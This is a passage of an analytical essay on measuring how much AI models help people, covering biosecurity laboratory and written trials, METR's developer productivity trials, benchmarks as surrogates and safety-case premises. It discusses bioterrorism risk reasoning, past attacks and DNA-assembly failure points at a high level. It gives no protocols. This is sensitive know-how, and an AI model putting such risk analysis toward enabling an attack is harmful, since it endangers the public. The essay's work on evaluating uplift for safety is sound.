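Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but they also had more time. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to an hour and a half on these tests. The result shows that a novice with AI and plenty of time can do better on a written test than an expert with less time and no AI. Experts might have beaten the novices if they had also had ninety minutes.

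Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a ratio for how well people and AI work together, which divides the score of people with AI by whichever is higher, the score of people alone or of the AI alone. It comes to about 0.5 for the molecular biology test, meaning that people lost half of what the model could have given them, and about 1.3 for Humanity's Last Exam, where the combination beat both. (Participants found some of the questions in that exam online, so its result deserves less trust.)

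Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Deferring more would be a mistake in a laboratory, because the models often got DNA assembly wrong in the laboratory trial, and someone who faithfully follows a wrong protocol can lose a week. Deference that raises uplift on one kind of task could lower it on another, so subgroup effects from a written test may not apply to laboratory work, even with the same people.

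Averages across tasks can also mislead when the target is a long project, because every step has to succeed. If a project has five independent steps and AI raises the chance of success at each from 50% to 60%, the chance of finishing rises from about 3% to about 8%, a much larger ratio than at any single step. But if nobody can do one of the steps, the chance is zero with or without AI. In this trial, neither group scored anything on one of the coding tasks. An average across tasks hides that result, even though it would be the most important one for a project that depended on that task.

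### Why the two biology trials disagree

The laboratory trial found no significant benefit from AI, so many people will conclude that AI helps with written biology tasks but not with laboratory work. From the counts in that trial, the odds ratio for finishing the core sequence is about 0.8, with a rough 95% interval of 0.2 to 3.0. This barely overlaps with the odds ratio interval for the written tasks, 2.63 to 6.87, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

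The task probably explains some of it, because a participant in a written test can score full marks by copying a correct answer from the screen. But the trials also differed in other ways:

| | Written and computer-based trial | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| People | Ten with mostly non-science backgrounds and 47 with technical ones | 153 adults, mostly undergraduates |
| AI | Several models with their usual safeguards | Leading models without safety classifiers |
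| Time | Hours per task | Eight weeks |
| Outcome | Marks for answers | Share of people who finished |

A single difference between two trials can't show how much each of the five possible causes contributed. The participants who answered written questions may have been better at using AI. The laboratory participants may have had more relevant knowledge of their own, since half of them studied a biological science. The size of the difference also depends on which laboratory result is used. For growing cells, the odds ratio is about 1.8, with an interval of roughly 0.9 to 3.5, which is much closer to the written result.

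To find out how much uplift depends on the task, researchers could randomly assign people to work with or without AI, and have everyone take a written test on a procedure and then carry it out. With the same people, models and time limits for both, a difference in uplift would be much easier to attribute to the task. Zhang and colleagues call the transfer to laboratory work an urgent open question, and it can't be answered from their numbers.

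### Novices or experts

Both trials studied novices, and some people in biosecurity think this is the wrong group to study for the gravest risks. Past attackers often had training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. On this view, AI could most help a person who has some expertise but is stuck on one or two problems. Such people also know what to ask and can recognize a bad answer, so they may benefit from a new model long before novices do. If so, a company that waits for evidence of uplift in novices would recognize the risk too late.

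The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If a country has 50 million adults, of whom 50,000 have relevant training, and one person in a million in either group wants to cause mass death, there would be about 50 such novices and 0.05 such experts. If AI raises each of these novices' chance of success by 0.01 percentage points, the expected number of successes rises by 0.005. AI would have to raise the experts' chance by 10 percentage points, a thousand times more, to have the same effect.

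This calculation is useful, but I'm wary of using it to defend novice trials, because an effect of 0.01 points is far too small for any trial to detect. It also assumes that trained people are no more likely than others to want to attack, that an expert's attack would do no more damage than a novice's, and that attackers work alone. Aum Shinrikyo is a counterexample to the last assumption, which matters because a group can recruit the expertise it lacks.

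The claim that experts benefit first is plausible but unsettled. Experts are better at using a model's answers, but they also need fewer of them. The trial by Zhang and colleagues can't show which effect is larger, because it gave AI only to novices and compared them with experts who didn't have it. Reweighting the results toward experts can't help, because the randomized comparison didn't include any.

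Trials are harder to run with experts than with novices because experts differ more from one another. They can range from a recent graduate to a professor with twenty years in virology, so chance differences between small groups could easily be larger than the effect of AI. Researchers could instead have each expert do one task with AI and a similar task without it, in random order, and compare that person's two results. They would need two equally difficult tasks, and would need to make sure that what people learned from the first didn't help them with the second.

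A trial could also recruit people with a range of experience, from beginners to working scientists, and measure how uplift varies with experience. This would show directly whether people with some training gain more than novices, and a developer could reweight the result for whichever mix of people it is worried about. Each group would have to be large enough to give a usable estimate, so the trial would cost considerably more than one with novices alone.

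## How an estimate goes out of date

If the tax office doubts that its result applies to shopkeepers, it can recruit some and run the study again. But it wants to keep its helpline closed for three years, and no study it runs now can test people as they will be at the end of that period.

Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, calls this a question of temporal validity, which is external validity when the target setting lies in the future, as he points out it always does. He was writing about politics and society, where the internet was changing the things researchers study, and he argued that "knowledge decay" can be a large source of error when a subject changes that quickly. He concludes that researchers can't combine findings from different dates into general knowledge without making strong assumptions.

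A reply, *Gnostic notes on temporal validity* (2024), suggests that this may be too pessimistic about research in practice. It argues that researchers can, and sometimes must, draw on what they already know, including how individual people's behaviour produces an effect. For example, a model that makes fewer mistakes about DNA assembly than the models tested in the laboratory trial would probably help more with that task. But such knowledge is a much better guide to the direction of a change than to its size.

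Reweighting can't replace such assumptions, because nobody in a 2025 trial used a 2027 model.

### What moves after a trial

Let A(t) be the share of people who succeed with AI at date t, and C(t) the share who succeed without it. Uplift at that date is

U(t) = A(t) − C(t)

A trial estimates both shares for one date, and either can change afterwards. Uplift can therefore stay the same because neither share has changed, or because both have risen by the same amount.

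| What changes | Success with AI | Success without AI | Uplift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better model | Up | Same | Up |
| An update that makes the model refuse more | Down | Same | Down |
| Better tools built around the model | Up | Same | Up |
| People get more practice with AI | Up | Same | Up |
| People get out of practice without AI | Same | Down | Up |
| The control group gets better tools | Same, or up a little | Up | Down |
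| Stronger outside defences | Down | Down | Usually down |

Newer models are the most obvious source of change. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 46% in October. These are a company's figures for its own agents working alone, so they don't measure uplift, but they show how much AI performance can change in seven months, only slightly longer than the laboratory trial's paper took to come out.

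A model can also change while keeping its name. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, and sorted the problems the interviewees described into nine challenges. The only challenge they rated as native to language models was that the model can change during a study without anyone telling the researchers. One interviewee had planned a study around a public model that could run code and install software. The model later began refusing far more requests, and the researchers couldn't get the earlier version back.

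If everyone in the AI group gets an update on the same day, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product over several weeks. If some participants get the update before others, people in the AI group are using different versions of the product, which weakens the study's internal validity. Short studies rarely have either problem.

Better tools can raise uplift without any change to the model. A chatbot that only answers questions leaves the user to carry out each step, while an agent built on the same model can run programs, read the errors and try again. Practice has a similar effect. One interviewee expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. People may also get worse at working without AI, or less willing to do it, which would raise uplift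 even if nobody got better at the task.

The tools available to the control group also change. Another interviewee noted that programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and that people stop calling some tools AI once they are used to them. If researchers forbid the control group from using any AI, its success rate stays fairly steady, but they are comparing AI users with a way of working that fewer and fewer people use. Allowing whatever tools are normal at the time makes the comparison more realistic, but estimates from different years no longer share a baseline.

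Outside defences are easy to overlook because most trials don't include them. Suppose suppliers start checking their customers, and half the attempts that would have succeeded now fail, with or without AI. If the success rates were 20% with AI and 10% without it, they fall to 10% and 5%. The uplift halves from ten percentage points to five, while the ratio stays at two. But if a laboratory trial gave participants their materials, repeating it would find the same uplift as before.

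### The moving baseline

Suppose a trial finds that 20% of people succeed with AI and 10% without it. Researchers repeat the trial a few years later and find that 50% succeed with AI and 40% without it, perhaps because ordinary web searches now return good AI-written answers.

| | First trial | Later trial |
|---|---|---|
| With AI | 20% | 50% |
| Without AI | 10% | 40% |
| Difference | 10 points | 10 points |
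| Ratio | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| With AI now, compared with the first control group | 10 points | 40 points |

People with AI are now 2.5 times as likely to succeed as before, so if 1,000 of them try, 500 succeed instead of 200. But anyone who tracks only the difference between success rates with and without AI will conclude that nothing has changed, and anyone who tracks only the ratio will conclude that AI matters less than it did.

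One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. If the reference point rises a little every year, people can miss a large rise in what anyone with a computer can do.

The ten points still correctly measure how much the success rate would fall today if people lost this AI system and kept everything else. They may badly understate the effect of AI as a whole, because the control group's improvement could come from AI in search engines. Comparing later results with the first control group gives 40 points, but this may overstate AI's effect because it credits AI with every improvement since, including better textbooks. The two later success rates can't show which error is larger, so someone has to find out why the control group improved.

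The same thing can happen when a developer compares each new model only with the best one already available, as Reflection did with Beam and Kimi K3. If each release raises success with AI by five points, no single comparison will look alarming, but after six releases the total rise will be thirty points.

### Repeating a study

Unlike a benchmark, an uplift study needs new participants each time it is run. One interviewee described reviewers asking why a team hadn't also tested another model, as if that were easy. Paskov and colleagues discussed studies with a median of 110 participants, and noted that a rigorous study of a long task can take months or years from design to completion.

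Even a faithful repeat of a study can be hard to interpret. Another interviewee said that if researchers brought the same participants back six months later, the participants would perform differently because they would be more familiar with language models. The difference between the old and new uplift estimates would combine the effects of the new model, practice and any changes to the control condition, and the repeat alone would not show how much each contributed.

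Paskov and colleagues rate the difficulty of interpreting results across models and time as a familiar problem that standard remedies can largely handle. That seems too optimistic. The usual remedy for an old result is to repeat the study, and their own interviewees explain why this is hard with AI. They held the interviews in July and August 2025, and only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the paper may miss problems that have appeared since or that companies have not disclosed.

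One interviewee wished studies would separate how well people use AI now from how well they would use a released model after a few years of practice.

### METR's two developer trials

METR has run nearly the same trial twice, partly with the same people, so its results are a good test of how an estimate goes out of date. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes the original trial, which ran from February to June 2025 with 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average.

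The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and METR randomly chose whether to allow or forbid AI on each one, so every developer worked under both conditions. When METR allowed AI, they could use any tool they liked, or none, and mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When METR forbade it, they could still use search engines, some of which have AI built in.

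The outcome was time, so the trial measured a relative change:

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers expected AI to reduce the time tasks took by 24%, while economists expected a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts 38%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. After finishing, the developers still believed that AI had reduced their time by 20%. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might well speed up developers in this exact setting.

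*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes a second trial, which METR started in August 2025. Ten of the original developers returned, and METR recruited 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. Together they submitted more than 800 tasks. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work on a task for some time on their own.

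| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes that AI went from slowing developers down to speeding them up within a year.

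The evidence that the effect changed is a little stronger. Among the returning developers, tasks with AI took 0.82 times as long as tasks without it, compared with 1.19 times in the original trial. The ratio therefore fell by about 31% (0.82/1.19 = 0.69). If the published intervals are 95% intervals and the two results are independent, the interval for this fall is roughly 5% to 50%, which barely excludes no change. The results aren't fully independent, however, because the same ten people contributed to both.

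Results can also vary because the true effect differs between trials, not just because of which tasks are randomly assigned to each group. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis of the original trial, estimates that repeated trials could find anything from −55% to +193%, even with no progress in AI, if the true effect varied between them as much as it does in medicine and economics. The range depends on that assumption, and it's probably too wide for a repeat by the same organisation with some of the same developers. It applies better to the 47 new developers, who worked on different kinds of projects. The gap between +19% and −4% could come from better AI, different people or different code.

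### A change in who takes part

The second trial had a worse problem because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI.

A trial can greatly underestimate AI uplift if developers hold back tasks where AI helps. Suppose developers have 100 tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for 60 of them and makes no difference to the other 40. In the later trial, the developers hold back 50 of the 60 tasks where AI helps. AI would save 30% of the time across all 100 tasks, but the trial would measure a saving of only 10% on the 50 that remain.

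| | Earlier trial | Later trial |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where AI halves the time | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Time saved across all 100 tasks | 10% | 30% |
| Helped tasks that developers hold back | 0 | 50 |
| Time saved on the tasks in the trial | 10% | 10% |

AI has become three times as useful, but the trial finds no change. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison for the 50 tasks the developers submitted. Those tasks no longer represent the developers' work, however, so the trial now estimates a different quantity.

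METR (2026) argues that its estimates are therefore likely a lower bound on the true speed-up for these developers. This argument depends on whether the developers can tell which tasks AI helps with. In the original trial, their forecasts were wrong by more than 40 percentage points on average. But people can overestimate AI on every task and still know where it helps most, so METR's argument is plausible but not certain.

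METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some developers who would otherwise have agreed to work without AI. The drop in willingness therefore doesn't only reflect how attached people had become to the tools. One developer finished none of the tasks METR assigned to the no-AI condition. Others found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running. Some also said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, in which case a change in time doesn't capture the whole effect.

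New recruits can't have caused the change in the returning developers' result, but differences between those who returned and those who didn't might have. Ten of the original 16 returned, and they may already have differed from the other six in early 2025. A fairer comparison would use those ten developers' own results from the original trial, and METR has published the data from both trials. That comparison still wouldn't correct for the tasks they held back the second time. To estimate that effect, researchers would need a list of all the work the developers did during the second trial, including what they chose not to submit.

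METR believes, largely from conversations with participants, that AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025. It calls its data very weak evidence about the size of the increase. That seems right, so a second trial with more than three times as many developers left METR less sure of the current effect than the original trial did.

### Measuring uplift when few people will work without AI

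METR considered several other designs. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to accept the no-AI condition. Assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise.

Surveys avoid the problem because nobody has to give up AI. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. If people exaggerated equally for each date, the rise could still be real. But they gave the 2025 figure from memory a year later, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Developers in the original trial also believed AI was saving them time when it actually slowed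 them down.

Staff at Anthropic gave a far higher figure later in the year. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that users of the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews that METR drew on for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can do little to check the figure.

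METR has also tried giving every participant the same task, so that nobody can hold back tasks that suit AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

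Everyone gets AI in this design, which avoids the refusals but leaves no control group without AI. It therefore compares two values of A(t) and provides no information about C(t). Fable 5 could be 1.8 times as fast as Opus 4.6 whether Opus 4.6 saved people a lot of time or none. The pilot covers only one task, and METR published it as an unpolished note. To keep comparing new models with Opus 4.6, METR would also need Anthropic to keep the old model available and unchanged.

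## Updating an old result for a newer model

A year after the tax office's study, the company behind the chatbot replaces it with a better one. The office has no time for another study, but it still has the chat logs of the twenty people who used the old chatbot. It could paste their questions into the new chatbot and check the answers. It could also give the new chatbot a tax exam, or ask accountants to guess how a new group of volunteers would do. These methods are faster than a new study because each replaces something the study measured with an assumption.

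| Method | What it uses | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying old questions | The new model's answers to what participants asked | People would ask the same things and act on better answers |
| Benchmark | The new model's test score | The model affects people's success only through what the test measures |
| Forecast | Experts' estimates | Experts know how a better model changes what people achieve |
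| New trial | New participants | For comparison with the old trial, the people and conditions are similar |

### What the chat logs showed

The chat logs from the laboratory trial are the best material so far for this kind of update. Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, used the logs and the participants' notebooks to work out where people with AI had gone wrong in assembling DNA, a task at which only 12 of the 77 succeeded.

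Before any hands-on work, participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 and choose a method for joining them. A model can do this from the sequences alone if the user gives it enough context, so AI should have been especially useful at this step.

In the original analysis, the trial's researchers counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so most of the failures appeared to come from a lack of hands-on skill. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, with the correct ones somewhere among them, so their requests didn't show that they knew which pieces they needed.

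Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recounted, using the pieces each person combined in their last attempt. They found that 27 people had used a wrong combination, including the four the original analysis had counted as wrong. Another four had the right pieces but the wrong method, which left 29 people who could have succeeded.

| People with AI | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI group | 77 | 77 |
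| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also had a workable method | – | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the hands-on step | 21% (12 of 56) | 41% (12 of 29) |

After the recount, the hands-on step looks about half as hard to get past as before. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, had already told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The recount gives some indication of how many people such answers may have stopped.

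Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the rate could be "as high as 41%", because nobody knows whether the people with a wrong plan would have failed in the lab anyway. The 95% interval is also wide, from about 26% to 59%, because the sample was 29 people.

Counting only the last attempt may push the rate up further. Suppose someone had the right pieces, made a hands-on mistake, blamed the pieces and switched to others. The recount would list this person as having picked the wrong pieces, even though the hands-on mistake caused their first failure. Someone who succeeded had no reason to switch. Counting every attempt in the notebooks would show how often this happened.

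Bad advice alone also can't explain the lack of uplift. In the internet group, 14 of 76 people assembled the DNA, slightly more than in the AI group, and they had to pick from the same 17 pieces. If half of them also picked wrongly, then the models' errors only left the AI group no better off than the internet group. Doing the same recount for the internet group would show whether AI made the choice easier, made it harder or had no effect.

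### Putting old questions to new models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made, and that the older models were much less robust to participants' poor prompts. They conclude that future trials with better models could find greater uplift.

Real questions from novices are valuable because they include the vague and confused ones that a test writer would leave out. Researchers can also easily put the same questions to every new model. But this comparison is only clearly fair for the first message in a conversation, because later messages depend on the old model's replies. If the old model recommended the wrong piece and the participant asked how to use it, a better model would not have prompted that question. A new model that answers it well may just be helping someone carry out a bad plan, and one that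 points out the error may get no credit if the graders expect an answer to the question.

A replay also can't show whether participants would have believed the new advice or what they would have asked next. They might have ignored a correct answer after spending a week on their own plan, or asked more ambitious questions if they had seen good advice from the start.

Choosing the right pieces is also only part of a plan. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark for planning this kind of DNA work, finds that frontier models can handle many of the individual operations but don't yet reliably combine them into a complete design that someone could carry out. Failed plans are typically well reasoned and confidently stated, and only someone who already knows what the experiment needs can see the error. Sampling several plans makes it more likely that one works, but a novice would still have to identify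 which one.

### A worked update

Suppose a 2026 model had given correct advice to all 60 people who requested materials, and that they had then succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who had a workable plan:

60 × (12 / 29) ≈ 25

About 25 of the 77 people with AI would have assembled the DNA instead of 12, raising their success rate from 16% to 32%. The internet group's rate was 18%, so the uplift would have changed from about −3 percentage points to +14.

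This calculation assumes that the 31 people with a wrong plan were as skilled at lab work as the 29 with a workable one. That is doubtful, because people who noticed that a model's advice was wrong may also have been more careful in the lab. It also assumes that everyone would have followed the correct advice and that nothing else, such as running out of time, would have stopped them. It leaves out the 17 people who never requested materials, some of whom might have kept going with a better model. It keeps the internet group at 18%, although people searching the web in 2026 may find better answers too.

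The result changes a lot with these assumptions:

| Assumption about people with AI | Successes out of 77 | Uplift if the internet group stays at 18% |
|---|---|---|
| The trial as it happened | 12 | −3 points |
| All 60 get a workable plan, but the extra 31 succeed half as often as the 29 | 18 | +5 points |
| All 60 get a workable plan and succeed equally often | 25 | +14 points |
| The 17 others also take part and succeed equally often | 32 | +23 points |

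Without any assumption about the 31 people's skill, the data are consistent with anything from 12 successes, if all of them would have failed, to 43, if all of them would have succeeded. The figure of 25 is a scenario rather than an estimate, because the trial has no evidence about how those 31 people would have done with a good plan.

The update also applies to just one task. Active Site describes the chance of finishing the core sequence as the product of the chances of succeeding at each of its three tasks. Multiplying the AI group's three success rates gives about 2%, but 5.2% finished, so people who succeeded at one task were more likely than others to succeed at the rest. Of the 12 people who assembled the DNA, four finished all three tasks. If 25 had assembled it and the same third had finished, the AI group would have had about eight finishers, well short of the thirteen needed for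 a significant result. Better advice could have doubled the number of finishers in the AI group, and the trial would probably still have reported no significant difference.

### When a benchmark can stand in for people

Most updates rely on benchmarks, because evaluators can run them before a model comes out. For example, SecureBio tested an unreleased model on virology questions and reported that it outperformed all of the experts it was compared with. SecureBio also used the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which it says measures a model's ability to assist with laboratory work. The test measures how many questions the model answers correctly, and whether that amounts to assistance depends on the person asking.

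Medical researchers call a measure that replaces the outcome they care about a surrogate. They might use blood pressure in place of strokes, for instance, because strokes take years to occur. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when this is legitimate. The treatment has to affect both the surrogate and the true outcome, and the two have to be related. The demanding condition is that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome:

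P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

In an AI trial, T is whether a person succeeds, S is the model's benchmark score, and Z is which model the person used. The condition requires that two models with the same score help people equally.

A correlation between score and success isn't enough. Doctors once gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with more of these were more likely to die. In a large randomised trial around 1990, the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but more than doubled the death rate, because they also affected the heart in other ways.

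AI models can affect people's success in ways that a benchmark doesn't measure. Suppose two models both answer 50% of a benchmark's well-written questions correctly, but only one of them can make sense of a novice's muddled question. Novices will do better with that one, so Prentice's condition fails. This seems to be a real problem, since the chat logs from the laboratory trial show that the models responded poorly to bad prompts. Two models could also differ in how often they refuse, or whether they ask the user for missing information.

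A better benchmark can remove some of these gaps. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks in which an AI agent interprets raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that benchmarks built around images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. But the new benchmark gives the agent the data, whereas many participants in the laboratory trial never showed the model a picture of their experiment, so they would not have benefited from a model that was better at interpreting such data.

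Ellison and colleagues find that models' recent gains on biology benchmarks are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers theorize are relevant to real-world risks. Those tasks are worth watching, but only trials with people can show whether scores on them predict uplift.

### Why a few trials can't validate a benchmark

In a drug trial, researchers measure the surrogate and the outcome in every patient, so a thousand patients provide a thousand pairs. But a benchmark score belongs to the model, so a trial in which a thousand people all use one model provides only one pair of score and uplift, however precisely it measures the uplift. The laboratory trial doesn't provide even one clean pair, because participants could switch between models.

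Suppose three trials have tested models that scored 20%, 40% and 60% on a benchmark, and found uplifts of 0, 5 and 10 percentage points. These results lie on a straight line, and extending it gives an uplift of 15 percentage points for a new model that scores 80%. But if each trial's uplift has an interval of ±8 percentage points, about as wide as in the laboratory trial, the interval for the new model is 15 ± 12, or roughly 3 to 27 percentage points. That interval assumes that the trend stays linear. Uplift could instead stay flat until models become reliable enough for a whole project and then rise steeply, and we can't rule that out from three results with this much error.

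If the three trials ran in successive years, the line might also reflect the passing of time more than better models. To separate the two, researchers would have to test weak and strong models in the same year, with the same kinds of people. They would need many such comparisons, and would then have to check that the benchmark predicts the result of a trial they hadn't used to draw the line. Hands-on biology trials are still rare, and most have been very small.

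In 2019, the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed a related method, the surrogate index, which uses several early results instead of one. Researchers use existing data to learn how the early results together predict a later one, then apply that relationship to people for whom they have only the early results. For a Californian job-training programme, the four economists could predict the effect on employment over nine years from the first six quarters.

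An uplift study could do the same with people's progress through the early steps of a project. This seems more promising than a benchmark score, since it measures what people do with a model's help. A trial might last a week and record who picked the right DNA, who grew cells and how many attempts they needed. Researchers could then use data from the eight-week trial's participants to predict how many people in the shorter trial would have finished the project.

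But this assumes that the relationship between completing the early steps and finishing stays the same, and a better model can change it. In 2025, participants who had the right pieces may have been unusually careful, because the models often recommended the wrong ones. Once a model gives everyone the right pieces, having them is no longer a sign of a careful participant, and a prediction based on the old data would be too high. The worked update above has the same weakness, since it applies the success rate of 29 people with a workable plan to everyone else.

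### Asking experts

Experts can take all of this into account informally, including things that nobody has measured. In a 2025 pilot, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, gave experts information from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises, and had them use it to estimate probabilities in a risk scenario. If experts do this for several levels of performance, a developer can test a new model and look up the experts' estimate for the level it reached. The researchers found the approach promising but in need of improvement.

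Asking experts for an estimate gives a probability rather than just a benchmark score, and it requires them to state which step of an attack they think AI makes easier. It doesn't add evidence about how benchmark scores translate into human success. Experts who have never seen a trial of people using a model at that level are guessing what such a trial would find.

Forecasters have a poor record of guessing how much AI helps people. Before both the laboratory trial and METR's first developer trial, they expected it to help much more than it did.

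Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about the models themselves, underestimating how fast they would improve. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran around the start of 2025, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched a team of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of the experts didn't expect a model to do that before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 appears to have done it within months. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models score 55% to 61%, which is comparable to such teams.

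Updating an old result by forecast requires correctly predicting both how capable a model will be at a future date and what people will be able to do with a model that capable. The errors in these two predictions run in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. A developer can avoid the first error by testing the model before consulting experts, who then only have to forecast what people will do with it. Two trials are too few to show how much to adjust the experts' forecasts, and forecasters whose recent estimates were too high may now guess too low.

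The survey also shows that people may not stick to a conditional forecast. After models had apparently met the forecast's condition, another group estimated the risk of a similar disaster in 2028. Their median was 0.3% before they learned the laboratory trial's results. This isn't a clean test, because the groups and questions differed and companies had added safeguards in the meantime. Still, a policy that relied on the 1.5% forecast would have treated the risk as five times as high as the second group did.

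### Running the trial again

A new trial avoids most of these assumptions, but METR warns in its account of the laboratory trial that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles. Even if trials ran twice a year, as some people have proposed, a developer would often have to make decisions about a model that no participant had used.

A continuously running trial would shorten the wait. Medical researchers did this during the COVID-19 pandemic with RECOVERY, a British trial that added and dropped treatments while still recruiting patients. An AI version could give one group only the internet, another an older model and a third the newest model. Suppose people with the older model succeed 20% of the time in the first year and 30% in the second. The model hasn't changed, so the extra ten points must come from chance, the people or their surroundings. If people with the newest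 model succeed 45% of the time in the second year, the fair comparison is with the older model's 30% that year, so the newer model adds 15 points rather than 25.

Such a trial needs a steady supply of participants, and developers have to keep the old model available. Researchers also have to compare each model's users with internet-only participants recruited at the same time, because pooling all internet-only participants since the trial began would mix the old baseline into the comparison.

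A cheaper option would be to repeat only the part of a trial that a new model is most likely to change. Picking DNA from a bank takes a computer but no laboratory, so researchers could randomly assign novices to the internet, a mid-2025 model or a current one, and record what they pick. In the laboratory trial, 29 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials (48%) ended up with a workable plan. Detecting a rise from 48% to 70% with 90% power would take about 100 people per group. The new trial would measure how many people get and follow correct advice, rather than assuming that everyone does, and would provide the missing figure for the internet group. The success rate for the laboratory work would still come from 29 people in the summer of 2025.

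## Uplift results as premises in a safety case

The tax office now has an old trial, its chat logs and a rough idea of what a better chatbot might add. Before the office can close the helpline, the finance ministry wants a written explanation of why taxpayers won't suffer. A safety case provides that explanation, including what a trial of forty volunteers can show about millions of tax returns, so the ministry doesn't have to work it out from the evidence alone.

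*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers maintain a safety case from the start of a system's development until they decommission the system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: the objectives a system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope in which the case holds.

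### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, drafted a case for a model that is too weak to help with serious cyberattacks. They used a common notation with claims, arguments and evidence, and added "defeaters", which are recorded doubts about whether the evidence supports a claim. The tax office's case could start like this:

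| Part | In the tax office's case |
|---|---|
| Claim | Closing the helpline will not raise the share of incorrect returns by more than one point |
| Argument | First-time filers need the most help, so if they manage with a chatbot, others will too |
| Evidence | The trial with forty volunteers |
| Defeater | Shopkeepers have harder returns than first-time filers |

Most arguments in the template use either decomposition or substitution. Decomposition splits a broad claim into parts, such as one claim for each kind of attack. Substitution replaces an untestable claim with a similar one that can be tested. For example, "the model can't help an amateur find weaknesses in a power grid's software" becomes "the model fails this set of hacking exercises". Each substitution needs a further claim that the two are similar enough. Uplift studies are almost always used in a safety case through substitution.

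Goemans and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model might be safe. It may be unable to cause a given harm even without safeguards (inability), its safeguards may prevent the harm (control), or it may be able to cause the harm but reliably not do so (trustworthiness). A finding of little or no uplift supports an inability argument.

### Six premises for an inability argument

Suppose a developer has run a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with and without its model, and found no significant uplift. To conclude that the model can't give meaningful help with a biological attack, the developer needs all of the following premises:

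| Premise | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Routes | The threat models cover the serious routes to the harm |
| Tasks | The tested tasks stand for steps that those routes need |
| Participants | Participants did at least as well as the people of concern would |
| Elicitation | Participants got as much from the model as users will during deployment |
| Detection | The study could have detected an uplift large enough to matter, and did not |
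| Duration | All of this stays true for the period of reliance |

Developers often leave such premises unstated. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish and defend their assumptions, and that outside experts review those assumptions. It argues that unless developers defend their assumptions, nobody should draw conclusions from an evaluation beyond the specific tests it used.

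### Routes and tasks

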